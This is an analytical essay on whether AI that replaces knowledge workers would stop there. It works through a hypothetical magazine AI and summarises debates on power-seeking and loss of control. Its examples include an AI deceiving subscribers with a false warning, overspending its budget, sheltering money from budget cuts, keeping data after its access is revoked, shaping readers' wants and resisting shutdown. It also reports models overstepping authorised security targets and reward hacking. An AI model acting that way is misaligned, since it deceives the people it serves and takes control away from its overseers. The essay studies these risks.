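# Would AI that can replace human writers and knowledge workers stop there?

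## The question, its premises and its terms

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now write articles, computer programs and market analyses that companies used to pay people to write. AI researchers and philosophers disagree about whether such systems will stay within that work or go on to gather money and access, resist correction and take decisions away from people. Within months of ChatGPT's launch, the computer scientist Wolfram (2023) asked in *Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History—or Not?* how far AI would go now that a machine could write a passable essay. A common answer is that it won't go much further, because an AI has no hunger or ambition and will stop once it has done the job people trained it to do. This answer may be right, but it combines several claims, each of which could be false even if the others are true.

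Most of the systems in question are language models, programs that take in text and produce more text. They are built on neural networks, huge webs of simple units whose billions of connections each carry an adjustable number. Developers train a model by changing these numbers little by little until its output comes closer to what they want, rather than by writing its behaviour line by line. The model first learns to reproduce the patterns of human writing. Later stages include reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour more likely when it earns a high score. This score, called the reward, stands in for what people want.

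An agent is an AI system that plans and acts over many steps, using tools such as a mailing system or a payment card, while a model alone can only answer. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, describes how agents are usually built. A person states an objective in ordinary language, the model draws up a plan, and the surrounding software carries it out and adjusts to what happens. An agent has many more ways to exceed its job than an AI that hands text to an editor.

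### The argument in four premises

Written out as an argument, the reassuring answer goes like this:

1. AI can do the work of writers and other knowledge workers.
2. What an AI aims at comes from its training and its instructions.
3. Training and instructions keep its aims tied to what people specify.
4. Doing the work gives it no other aims.

So an AI that can replace these workers will stop at replacing their labour.

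Both sides can accept premise 1, but it settles very little about the other premises. Tarsney describes the orthogonality thesis, which holds roughly that a system's intelligence has no intrinsic relationship to its ultimate aims. If that's correct, an AI's skill at writing magazine features doesn't guarantee that its aims are either benign or sinister.

An aim can come from training without anyone having specified it, so premises 2 and 3 are separate claims, though they are easy to confuse. Wolfram supports premise 2, arguing that as long as AIs are purely digital systems, their goals have to come from outside, starting with the prompt. But Wolfram also thinks that no set of rules could guarantee that a powerful AI never does anything bad, because in general the only way to find out what a sufficiently complex computation will do is to run it. This counts against any version of premise 3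 that includes a guarantee, but it doesn't show that the surprises will involve grabbing resources. Premise 3 also may not need to hold exactly. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, points out that people's values differ from one another too, so the question is how close an AI's aims have to be to human values, and nobody knows.

Grace also gives the clearest picture of how premise 4 could be true. It is a system made of an enormous number of reflexes, such as "if in the hallway, move north" and "if in the kitchen, raise hands." Such a system might reliably tidy a house or run someone's social media presence, and nothing in it would push it to look for strange new ways to make the house tidier. Premise 4 looks safe if systems of roughly this kind can do most office work, but less safe if the work needs something more single-minded.

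Even if all four premises are true, they show only that an AI will aim at what people specify. The conclusion that it will stop at replacing labour also requires an unstated fifth premise, that people will specify only labour. That premise is a claim about people, so good engineering can't make it true.

### A magazine, its writer and what people want

Suppose the publisher of a gardening monthly lays off a staff writer and gives the job to an AI built on a model rented from an AI company. For a year, the editor sends the AI briefs and it returns articles. Then the publisher, pleased with the savings, connects the AI to the subscriber list, gives it a marketing budget of $5,000 a month, and has the editor tell it to get more subscribers to open the newsletter.

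The AI sends the next newsletter with the subject line "There is a problem with your subscription", and far more people open it. The AI did what the editor asked, but the editor, who meant for the newsletter to become something people look forward to, is appalled.

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, illustrates the same gap with King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and got his wish. Gabriel's other example shows that the gap can also arise when the goal is a score instead of a verbal request. An AI trained to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners circled endlessly, collecting points, and never finished the race.

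"What people want" can therefore mean the editor's instruction (the words they typed), their intention (what they meant by those words), their considered preference (what they would want if well informed and thinking clearly) or their interest (what is good for them). Suppose the editor intends to mail every subscriber daily, unaware that this will drive half of them away. An AI that sends the daily mail follows the editor's intention but not their considered preference. Considered preference and interest can also differ, because an editor who knows all the facts might still choose to hand over every commissioning decision and let their own judgement weaken. Gabriel, drawing on Hume, argues that people who are fully informed and reason well can still want things that harm themselves or others.

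Gabriel's own list also includes revealed preferences, which are what a person's behaviour suggests they prefer, and values, meaning what the AI morally ought to do. Values in this sense are not about what any particular person wants. Revealed preferences are better treated as evidence of what people want than as another kind of want, since people click on things that do them no good, and people who have had little learn to ask for less. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) extends that caution to all preferences. It argues that people construct preferences from their values, norms and reasons, so a preference is useful evidence of those things but a poor final target.

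AI companies say they want their models to do more than follow instructions literally. In October 2026 OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that the revised version is founded on faithfulness to human intent. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's counterpart, says that the company's Claude models should read requests "neither too literally nor too liberally" and also give weight to a user's long-term flourishing.

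An AI that reads people generously may start acting on its own theory of what they'd like. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes how OpenAI tries to prevent this. An agent that books a business trip under a $4,000 cap must not exceed the cap, even if doing so would serve the user's interests. Under that rule, the magazine's AI must stop at $5,000 of advertising, even if it predicts with high confidence that $6,000 would delight the publisher. According to CNA, OpenAI concedes that its models don't yet fully reflect the document.

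We also need to ask whose wants count. The magazine example has a developer (the AI company), a customer (the publisher), a user (the editor, or a subscriber who sends in a question about roses) and a public that includes everyone else the AI's work affects. Askell and colleagues compare the customer to a business owner who takes on a worker from a staffing agency, where the agency's rules of conduct come first. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes a similar arrangement at OpenAI, in which the company sets limits, developers direct their applications within those limits, and users steer within what remains.

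A ranking of this sort settles whose instructions the AI follows, but not how much it owes to people who give it no instructions. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) asks whether developers should factor in the goals and well-being of people other than the user. If the publisher tells the AI to sell the subscriber list to a pesticide company, an AI that complies is doing what people want in the sense that it follows the customer's instruction, though the subscribers would object.

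In premise 3, "what people specify" means only what they ask of an AI or train it to aim at. That may fall short of what they intend and may be bad for them. An AI could fully satisfy premise 3 and still send the alarming subject line.

### When an AI wants something, and when it goes further

In this report, an AI wants an outcome if it has a stable tendency to bring that outcome about across varied situations, whether or not it feels anything. *ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, a much-discussed online post, defines wanting in nearly the same way, as continuing to steer back towards an outcome whatever obstacles turn up.

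In a comment on that post, the researcher Paul Christiano objected that if "the AI wants X" only means that it comes up with good, adaptable plans for X when someone prompts it to, then a different prompt changes what it wants, and there is little to fear. Arguments about dangerous AI depend on wants that people can't redirect so easily, and it's misleading to show that AI has the first kind of want and then draw conclusions about the second. Another commenter gave a chess program as an example of the first kind. It plans superbly, but it does nothing if its opponent tips over the board, because it doesn't understand that the game is taking place in a room.

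So suppose the magazine's AI works hard on Monday to get more people to open the newsletter. If it stops on Tuesday, when the editor asks it to write about compost, it has shown no lasting goal of raising opens. It would show one if it kept finding ways to raise opens after the editor told it to stop.

Wants of this kind also vary in strength. Grace imagines a spectrum of machines for keeping a room at 68 degrees, with an ordinary thermostat at one end and, at the other, a system that upgrades the house, buys research and builds a mining empire to maintain that temperature. Both tend towards the same outcome, but only the second is alarming, because it takes far more opportunities to bring that outcome about.

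Going further means doing more than the assigned work, and its mildest form is overstepping permissions. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a system's affordances, the means of acting that its surroundings offer, from its permissions, the authorisations people give it to use them. If the magazine's payment card has a $20,000 limit and the AI is allowed to spend $5,000, it has the affordance to spend the other $15,000 but not the permission, so it oversteps if it spends $5,600.

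Holding resources or resisting correction is more serious. For example, the AI might put unspent money in a prepaid advertising account so that next month's budget cut has no effect, or keep a copy of the subscriber list after the editor has withdrawn its access. Power-seeking means acquiring resources, access or freedom from oversight beyond what the task needs. The term applies to these cases, but not to buying advertisements with an advertising budget.

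In the most serious grade, people lose control of decisions, so the publisher can no longer decide what the magazine prints or whom it mails. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) takes up a distinction between active loss of control, in which AI systems circumvent or oppose human oversight, and passive loss of control, in which people delegate important decisions to AI because competitors are doing so or because they trust it. The publisher might lose control of the magazine because an AI locks everyone out of the accounts, or because the publisher still relies on a cooperative AI a few years after the last employee who understood the accounts has left.

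These grades sort cases by what the AI does or ends up controlling. Stix and colleagues instead sort them by how much damage an event does and how hard it is to interrupt, on a scale from "deviation" to human extinction. The two methods can rank cases differently, since a small overstep by an AI that runs a power grid could do more harm than an AI collecting a large number of gardening subscribers. Stix and colleagues also found no agreed definition of "loss of control". They quote a bill from US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that applies the phrase both to an AI that operates beyond its intended scope and to one that subverts its own shutdown. When the phrase is used this loosely, people can easily present an AI's overspending as evidence of a takeover.

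### Where the challenges strike

One challenge to the reassuring view is that "human wants degrade", and the phrase has two meanings that call for opposite responses.

Trained wants are the wants that people have trained into an AI. They weaken if they lose their influence on the AI's behavior as it grows more capable. Suppose the AI company trains its model to be honest, and the model is honest for as long as it only writes about tulips. A more capable successor runs the whole subscription business, meets situations that nobody foresaw in training, and begins to mislead subscribers when the truth would lead them not to renew. The possibility that trained wants weaken in this way is an objection to premise 3.

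The phrase can also refer to human wants. Worsening of human wants is a change in what people want, caused by AI, that they would not endorse if they were informed and free of its influence. Suppose the magazine's AI finds that worried gardeners renew their subscriptions, and it fills two years of issues with blight and beetles until readers crave the next alarm and the magazine is giving them exactly what they ask for. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that if the only test is whether a system satisfies people's expressed preferences, a system that respects those preferences and one that shapes them can both pass. The definition includes "free of its influence" because readers whom the AI has already changed might endorse the result. A reader who learns about soil and loses interest in chemical sprays has also changed, but their wants haven't worsened, because they would stand by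 their reasons for the change.

A worsening of human wants undermines the unstated fifth premise but none of the four stated ones, because people whose wants have shifted may ask for more than labour, or stop caring who makes the decisions. It therefore calls for the opposite response to a weakening of an AI's trained wants. Making an AI more faithful to what people ask for would remedy that weakening, but it would only supply the anxious gardeners more efficiently.

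A different objection to premise 4 is instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals will seek the same means, such as resources and survival. If the thesis holds for the AI at the magazine, the goal of getting more newsletter opens would already give it some reason to seek a bigger budget.

The remaining challenge is that people may give some AI a drive to acquire resources. The publisher could tell the AI to make the $5,000 grow, reinvest the proceeds and keep going. An AI that obeyed would satisfy premises 2 and 3, and premise 4 as well, since the aim came from the instruction and not from the work. But it wouldn't stop at replacing a writer. Selection could produce a similar drive without any such instruction, if the versions of an AI that make the most money get copied. People keep some control over the result if they choose which versions to copy. But if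 copies spread by their own success, premise 2 is also in doubt, because what the surviving AIs aim at would depend on what helps them spread.

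## What an AI needs in order to replace a knowledge worker

Premise 1, that AI can do the work of writers and other knowledge workers, might mean that AI can produce a text, complete a project or hold a job. An AI can lead to someone losing a job without being able to hold that job. When the gardening magazine's publisher laid off the staff writer, the AI could only turn a brief into an article. The editor still chose the subjects, checked the facts and haggled with the photographer.

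### Texts, projects and jobs

To write a text, an AI needs instructions and some skill with words. It doesn't need to remember earlier articles, and what it writes has no effect until a person reads it and acts on it.

Projects are harder. If the editor asks for a special issue on drought, with a planting chart, a web page and a short video, the AI has to order the steps sensibly, work in several programs, notice when a step has failed and remember what it has already tried. Remembering is difficult because a language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once (its context window). Developers usually get round this by having the model summarise its work so far and continue from the summary, but the summary may leave out why an earlier fix failed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the 2026 launch announcement for the model of that name, describes a newer method, in which the model keeps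 notes as it works and can search its earlier context windows. The model can also use ordinary software, for example to fill in web forms or update customer records.

A knowledge worker needs access and authority as well as ability. A magazine gives its staff writer a mailbox, an expense account and the authority to commission a photograph, and an AI in the same post would need them too. It would also need a memory that lasts for months, some tact with people who have their own plans, and the judgment to know when to decide for itself and when to ask. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra asks questions when the answer could change the outcome and meanwhile continues with work that doesn't depend on the reply. If nobody answers, it makes sensible assumptions where it can, but waits for a reply before making consequential decisions.

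An AI's access to accounts and money matters most to whether it would stop at replacing knowledge workers. An AI that only returns text can mislead its editor, but it can't overspend a budget.

### How much of the work AI can do

The scores on job-like tests range from very high to rather low, depending on what the testers count as work.

GDPval, a test built by OpenAI, is close to a test of single assignments. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 mostly digital occupations, and each takes a professional about seven hours on average. According to Epoch AI, a research group, an expert in the field compares the AI's work with a human professional's without knowing which is which. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reported that the top AI won or tied 74% of these comparisons as of February 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reported a figure of 84.9% by April.

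In an older breakdown of the results, reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 won only 14% of comparisons when the product was plain text, against 48% for PowerPoint slides. Models have improved a lot since then, so the 14% is out of date. But the gap may mean that an attractive layout sways some graders, and Brand and Burnham don't know what, if anything, prevents this.

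The Remote Labor Index, a much harder test for AI, consists of 240 real projects that freelancers had completed on the hiring platform Upwork, from architectural drawings to animated advertisements. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the average project took 28.9 hours of human work and cost $632.60, though the medians were 11.5 hours and $200. Evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least equal to the freelancer's. The best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects when the test came out in 2025. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

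In one failed project, a client wanted realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom, rendered from a 3D model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 built a crude, untextured model and then made an attractive picture with an image generator. Someone who looked only at the picture would have thought the job was done. The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human evaluators with an AI judge, which accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while the humans accepted 6.25%. To catch the bathroom failure, a judge has to open the 3D file and inspect it, and AI judges are weak at the same software skills as the AI workers they grade. A publisher that replaces both the writer and the editor with AI runs a similar risk that the editor will miss the writer's mistakes.

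Projects that take people longer aren't necessarily harder for AI. On the Remote Labor Index, AI success rates don't fall as the time a person needs goes up. Models can finish some digital art in minutes when a person would need hours, but they struggle to transcribe music, which a skilled musician does quickly.

AI has advanced furthest in programming, and even there the hard part is working out what nobody wrote down. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a test of whether maintainers of open-source software could accept an AI's changes into their own projects. The maintainers set the tasks and the grading criteria, spending over 40 hours on each task. If a bug report mentions one faulty piece of code, for example, a thorough programmer also fixes the same fault in the piece next to it. A solution that fails any essential criterion scores zero, and other solutions earn partial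 credit. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% in October 2026, and Newsbricks' *Claude Fable 5.2 & Mythos 5.2 Launches With Major AI Upgrade* gives 49.1% for Anthropic's next release, Fable 5.2. Because scores include partial credit, 49.1% doesn't mean that the model finished half the tasks.

When the goal is clear and easy to check, models can already do enormous projects. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* describes a test in which AI has to rebuild existing programs without seeing their code. In mid-2026, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt one program in 14 hours for $251, a job that would have taken an engineer 2 to 17 weeks. Every model failed on the largest programs. TechRadar's *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’* reports that in November, more than 1,000 agents running on Fable 5.2 produced a working prototype of an operating system after eight days of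 writing, testing and reviewing code.

None of these tests measures whether an AI can hold a job. Brand and Burnham point out that in GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, the AI gets a single prompt with everything it needs and returns finished files. The instructions don't change partway through, and the AI doesn't have to consider company strategy. The Remote Labor Index also leaves out projects that involve working with clients or take a long time to evaluate, such as improving a website's search ranking. Building a newsletter's readership would also be left out because it takes a long time to evaluate. Brand and Burnham conclude that even top scores would mean people do more delegating and checking, but wouldn't show that AI can take over whole professions.

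Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, and that each engineer's daily output of code was more than 45 times the 2024 level. The company still has engineers, but they spend more of their time directing and reviewing. Code is also only part of the work. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic used ratings from its own models to estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

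Writers began losing work well before AI could do any of this. *Who Is AI Replacing?* (Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, 2025) found that after ChatGPT launched, posts for writing and coding work on a large freelancing platform fell by 21% relative to posts for work that depends more on manual skills. *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) found that freelancers in the most exposed occupations lost both jobs and earnings, and that a record of good work didn't protect them. Both studies cover short-term freelance work, so they don't show what happened to staff writers. But clients stopped hiring some freelancers even though the chatbots of that period had no lasting memory, held no budget and mostly just returned text.

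### Whether the work needs an agent

If AI can replace writers while doing so little, perhaps nobody needs to build AI that could go further. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested something similar in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012). He thought very powerful AI could work as what he called a tool, as Google Maps does. Google Maps works out a good route and displays it, and the driver decides whether to take it.

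The engineer Eric Drexler developed a more ambitious version in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He proposes that AI could do everything people want from it as a large collection of services, each performing a bounded task with limited time and resources. One service could develop new services, so the collection could keep improving without containing any single agent that pursues goals in the world. At the magazine, one service might draft articles while another checked facts and another suggested subject lines. Only the publisher would have the goal of making the magazine grow.

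Somebody still has to join the services together, however, and the essayist Gwern Branwen's objection applies to that step. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), Gwern argues that agents will beat tools for two reasons. First, a person who has to read and approve every step is slow and expensive, so a company that lets its AI act will outcompete one that doesn't. Second, a system that chooses its own actions can also choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and where to direct its computing effort, which makes it more capable than a system that only takes in what people feed it. If that's right, even a customer who only wants good answers will get better ones from an agent.

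Gwern's economic argument has held up well. People now pay for systems that act, and one of those rebuilding tasks was a programming job that ran for 19 days without human involvement. No editor could approve each step of a job like that. But the way people organise these agents also partly fits Drexler's picture. For the 2026 runs of the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety had one agent do the work and another criticise it as a demanding client would. Each project was limited to 24 hours and $50, or $150 for Fable 5. An agent with a fixed assignment, a deadline and a spending cap is still an agent, but it's also close to what Drexler means by a service.

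So "agent or tool?" combines two questions, whether the system acts without asking and whether its aims are open-ended. Competition clearly pushes companies towards systems that act without asking. It's much less clear that competition pushes them towards systems with open-ended aims, and only those systems would be likely to treat the whole world as resources for growing a magazine.

Grace argues that the alarming kind of goal-directedness is utility maximisation, which means always choosing whatever the system expects to score highest on one fixed scale of value. On many such scales, a maximiser has a reason to control anything that gives it leverage, which could be nearly everything. But no physical system can do the calculations that perfect maximisation requires. Real systems are what Grace calls pseudo-agents, which push towards an outcome without taking every effective opportunity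 to achieve it. People are pseudo-agents too. A shop manager who wants higher sales, for example, usually doesn't consider bribing the planning officer to block a rival.

Customers would, to some extent, pay for an AI that is closer to a maximiser. People give an AI a goal to save themselves the trouble of working out the strategy, and a stronger maximiser would save them more trouble. But Grace notes that such a system is also a nuisance when people can't state exactly what they want, because it pursues the mistakes in an instruction as energetically as the rest of it. Employers often prefer staff who predictably follow the rules to staff who advance the company's success in ways nobody foresaw.

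Some people reply that an agent with inconsistent preferences will correct them, since they leave it worse off by its own standards. Grace accepts that this creates some pressure towards consistency, but doubts that it reliably produces a maximiser. Suppose a system prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that its ranking of oranges and pears is inconsistent with its other preferences and decides to value them equally, but its preferences are still circular. Grace admits that such changes may be rarer than ones that help, but the example shows that self-correction needn't produce a single coherent goal.

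The weak point in this reassuring picture is that a company will tolerate an agent's side effects as long as they fall on other people. The publisher may dislike an AI that alienates subscribers but not mind if it floods a rival's comment pages. Grace concedes that the market will probably settle on more agency than is good for society, and doubts only that it will settle on a very high degree. In 2022 Grace also described a possible future in which customers mostly wanted systems that turn an input into an output, as the early GPT models did. Customers have since turned out to want agents too, which supports Gwern's argument but doesn't show that they want maximisers.

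### Who hands over the accounts

Somebody has to grant an AI the access that a job requires, so its abilities alone can't determine how quickly it will take over jobs. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan make this point central to *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI to keep improving fast and to transform society, but they think its effects will come only as fast as people and organisations change. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. The test results above fit that pattern, since one can check whether a rebuilt program behaves exactly like the original, but satisfying its maintainer's unstated wishes is an open-ended task.

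The obvious evidence against this view is Anthropic's figures, which show Claude going from leading almost none of the company's research to leading about a quarter of it in six months. But Anthropic makes the model, understands it unusually well and has strong reasons to reorganise around it. A regional insurer or a school board will move more slowly. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan also take seriously the possibility that AI research will be automated, so fast change inside an AI company doesn't refute them. They're probably right about most workplaces, at least for some years. This isn't very reassuring, though, because the same institutions decide what access an AI gets, and one in a hurry can give it a payment card in an afternoon.

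### What ability alone shows

Suppose premise 1 is true in its strongest sense and AI can hold the writer's job with all the accounts that go with it. It would need no extra ability for the milder ways of going further, just as a bookkeeper needs no skill beyond bookkeeping to steal from the firm. An AI that can plan a campaign, pay for advertisements and keep records for months can also overspend its budget or shelter leftover money from the next cut. The ability to plan around obstacles, which is useful in the job, would be just as useful for getting around rules.

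Whether an AI does any of this depends on its propensity, meaning what it tends to do when it has a choice. A propensity can weaken as ability grows. GPT-6 Astra is a far better hacker than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but when OpenAI gave both models difficult or impossible security tasks without the usual safeguards, Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. Other models have broken into real companies' systems during security tests, so we can't assume that restraint comes with skill. But more skill can prevent some oversteps, because an agent sometimes exceeds its authority when it fails to infer a limit its user left unstated.

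Taking control from people who are trying to keep it requires abilities that a writer's job does not. The publisher can call the bank or cancel the contract with the AI company, and the AI would have to foresee those moves and survive them. Success at the job is therefore weak evidence that an AI could take control this way. But it wouldn't need these abilities if people had already left the decisions to it.

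## The argument that AI has only the wants people give it

An AI that could take the magazine away from its publisher would still need a motive to do so. Defenders of premises 2 and 4 think it would have no source for one. They argue that people have rivals and fear death because of how they came to exist, and that AI came to exist differently.

### Intelligence without ambition

The computer scientist Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on the neural networks behind today's AI. He and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made this argument in a 2019 Scientific American article, *Don't Fear the Terminator*. They define intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal. Intelligence in this sense is a means to a goal and doesn't determine what the goal is. Natural selection gave animals their goals by building drives to survive and reproduce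 into even the simplest nervous systems. Among our primate ancestors, intelligence also helped individuals dominate others and have more offspring, which is why people tend to associate intelligence with dominance. AI didn't evolve by natural selection, so it never needed a survival instinct, and its intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

Zador and LeCun's best evidence comes from elephants. Female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups with no clear hierarchy, while the males often fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. The males are presumably about as clever as the females, so cleverness can't be what makes them fight. Zador and LeCun also claim, without offering evidence, that the people who seek power are rarely the smartest.

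So far the argument looks right, and it's close to the orthogonality thesis, which many people who worry about AI also accept. But the essay then goes from "AI has no evolved drive" to "AI has no drive", and natural selection is only one way of getting a drive. An AI might get one from its training, from an instruction or from the human writing it learned to imitate. It might also work out that money would help with whatever it's doing. The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes a similar point about survival when he says that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. The essay doesn't rule out any of these possibilities.

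The argument still has some force, because a thing is less likely when its usual cause is missing. Zador and LeCun give a good answer to people who fear a power-hungry AI only because clever animals are often power-hungry. They have much less to say to people who fear it for other reasons.

### What LeCun and Zador have said since

LeCun has changed his reasons but kept the same conclusion. In a Twitter post quoted in Futurism's *Yann Thoughts*, he wrote that AI assistants would have "hardwired drives to submit and not dominate". In August 2025, according to TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun*, he proposed building AI so that it can only pursue the objectives people give it, within guardrails. He thought two guardrails were essential, empathy and submission to humans, and called them the AI equivalent of instincts or drives. The Decoder lists some simpler ones, such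 as not swinging an arm around near people while holding a kitchen knife.

The 2019 essay argued that AI was safe because nothing had given it an animal's drives, whereas this argument says AI will be safe because engineers will give it the right ones. The kitchen-knife rule may only be a precaution against clumsiness. But an AI that already does what people ask would hardly need a drive to submit, unless that drive is what makes it do what they ask. In that case, somebody has to build the drive correctly.

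By LeCun's own account, the AI systems that now write articles are not safe by design. In a Paris talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he called for AI that is, and contrasted it with language models, whose safety depends on fine-tuning, meaning further training on selected examples. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he explains that developers can fine-tune a model on the common questions, but there is an endless supply of uncommon ones, and on those a model that seemed brilliant can suddenly produce nonsense. He was talking about competence, but good conduct that depends on examples could have the same gaps. He also predicted in that conversation that AI will work like a staff of diligent research assistants and that "we will still be their boss". His best argument for this applies to machines he hopes to build, not to the magazine's AI.

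LeCun repeated in Seoul in October 2026 that an AI takeover is science fiction. As 박 (2026) reports in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, he said that current AI isn't smart enough to control humanity and that developers can fine-tune language models to avoid dangerous answers. The first point may stop being true as AI improves, whereas the 2019 argument would hold however clever AI became. The second relies heavily on fine-tuning, which he had called inadequate.

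Zador has come to see the setting of goals as a hard problem. Middlebrooks (2024), in *How Anthony Zador thinks neuroscience can help improve AI*, interviewed him about what engineers could learn from brains, and he named alignment as in some sense the most fundamental of his interests. By alignment he means getting a system to balance many objectives at once. Engineers usually add the objectives together, each multiplied by a weight:

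total score = λ₁ × (objective 1) + λ₂ × (objective 2) + …

Zador calls this impoverished and brittle. He wants a robot that washes his dishes and doesn't step on him. Say it earns one point per clean dish and loses 100 points for stepping on its owner. Then stepping on him raises its score if that lets it clean 101 more dishes. If the engineers raise the penalty to a million, the robot might not cross the kitchen while anyone is home. Animals balance competing goals much better. A starving animal stops eating and runs when a predator turns up, then goes back to the food later. Zador doesn't think anyone knows how biology does this or how to build it into a machine.

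He also thinks a useful robot needs some regard for its own survival. Evolution can greatly weaken the survival drive, as it has in ants, which readily die for their colony, but nobody wants a robot that wanders into a lava pit. None of this contradicts the 2019 essay, since people would still choose the objectives, though the essay's phrase "whatever goals we set" made choosing them sound easy.

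### Goals from outside the computation

Wolfram supports premise 2 with a point about computation in general. A computation follows its rules, but the rules don't determine which of the countless possible computations are worth doing. People get their sense of what's worth doing from a long biological and cultural history. A purely digital system isn't part of that history, so its direction has to come from outside.

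Part of this argument is true by definition, because Wolfram thinks AI can't define what *we* would consider a goal. But an AI could have a stable tendency to pile up advertising credit, and so have a want in the sense that matters here, even if nobody considered that a worthwhile goal. Wolfram expects an eventual "civilization of AIs" with its own history, whose activity people will be no more able to explain by goals and purposes than they can the weather. That activity could still be harmful, just as a hurricane does damage without having goals.

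In the other half of his essay, he warns that no set of rules can guarantee good behaviour, because of what he calls computational irreducibility. He says the only systematic way to avoid surprises is to build AI that doesn't use the full power of computation. The two halves are consistent, since the editor at the magazine can give the AI its goal without knowing for certain what it will do with it. Anyone who quotes the first half as reassurance ought to quote the second half too.

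A goal that people give an AI can change as the AI pursues it. If an editor tells an AI to "get more people to open the newsletter", the AI has to work out smaller aims that the editor didn't specify, such as choosing an hour to send it, finding out which subscribers ignore it and writing a subject line they won't ignore. Most of these aims are harmless, and the AI drops them when it's done. But one of them could become "make people think there's a problem with their subscription". The AI could get there from the editor's instruction through steps that each made some sense, without any drive of its own.

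Irreducibility shouldn't be too alarming, though. Economies and human rulers are irreducible too, and Wolfram grants that even an irreducible system has some predictable features. For example, we might be able to predict that the magazine's AI won't spend more than $5,000, especially if the bank declines any payment that would exceed that limit.

Wolfram also describes a bot that no longer has an identifiable owner. It has made friends on social media and pays its running costs from donations and advertisements. Somebody presumably gave the bot its aims, so premise 2 is true of it. But that doesn't help anyone who now wants the bot to stop, and its friends may object if someone deletes it.

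Wolfram doesn't appear to have changed his mind. He reissued the essay as an ebook in 2026 with the same section headings, and the publisher's description still gives people the job of defining goals.

### Two meanings of "goal"

The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?* (2026), thinks the fear of AI domination depends on using the word "goal" for two different things. He says evolved creatures have drives that persist in every context, belong to a coherent self and come with a deep urge to stay alive, while digital systems have narrow, short-sighted targets that depend on context and involve no self. His example, in an essay for Human Progress, is again a chess program, which won't resist a reboot even when it's one move from checkmate.

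Boudry applies the same distinction to deception. Some moths have wing patterns that fool predators. The moth doesn't know it's deceiving anyone, but its genes have a stake in the trick, because they spread if it works. A deployed language model has no such stake, since fooling a particular user doesn't affect its future copies. So on his view, a language model only appears to deceive, just as a chatbot that declares its undying love only appears to be in love.

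That's a reasonable way to use the word "deception", but a subscriber who renews because of a false warning has still been misled. Boudry accepts that the appearance of deception can be worrying enough. The distinction matters more for predicting what an AI will do. A deceiver with a stake should deceive wherever that serves its interests, while a mimic should do so only where the context calls for it. It's possible to test which of these an AI resembles without settling what "deception" means. Boudry's argument also covers only deployed models. During training, reinforcement learning can reward answers that fool the grader, even if the model has no interests.

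The bigger problem is that Boudry's two kinds of goal leave out a third. An agent could keep trying to increase newsletter opens for months, through changes of software and staff, with no self and no fear of death. One reader replied to Boudry that agents already pursue goals for about an hour and that the length doubles roughly every seven months. The one-hour figure is out of date, given the agent that programmed for 19 days. But whether the agent gives up the goal when someone tells it to matters more than how long it works, because even a very long job can be bounded.

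Boudry answers that designers should make an AI's goals conditional and time-bounded, so that it pursues a target only while it's running and always subject to further instructions. He suggests adding a rule that any resistance to shutdown sets the AI's reward to zero. This is sensible advice about how to build AI, but the original claim was about what AI is like. The reward rule also has to take effect during training, when developers give the reward. Telling a finished model that resistance will reduce its reward makes a difference only if training has already made the model responsive to such statements.

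He makes a large exception for AI systems that copy themselves in the wild. If they competed over millions of rounds, he would expect real drives for self-preservation to appear, and he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. He thinks today's AI is more like a domesticated animal, because people decide which versions get copied.

### Motives borrowed from human writing

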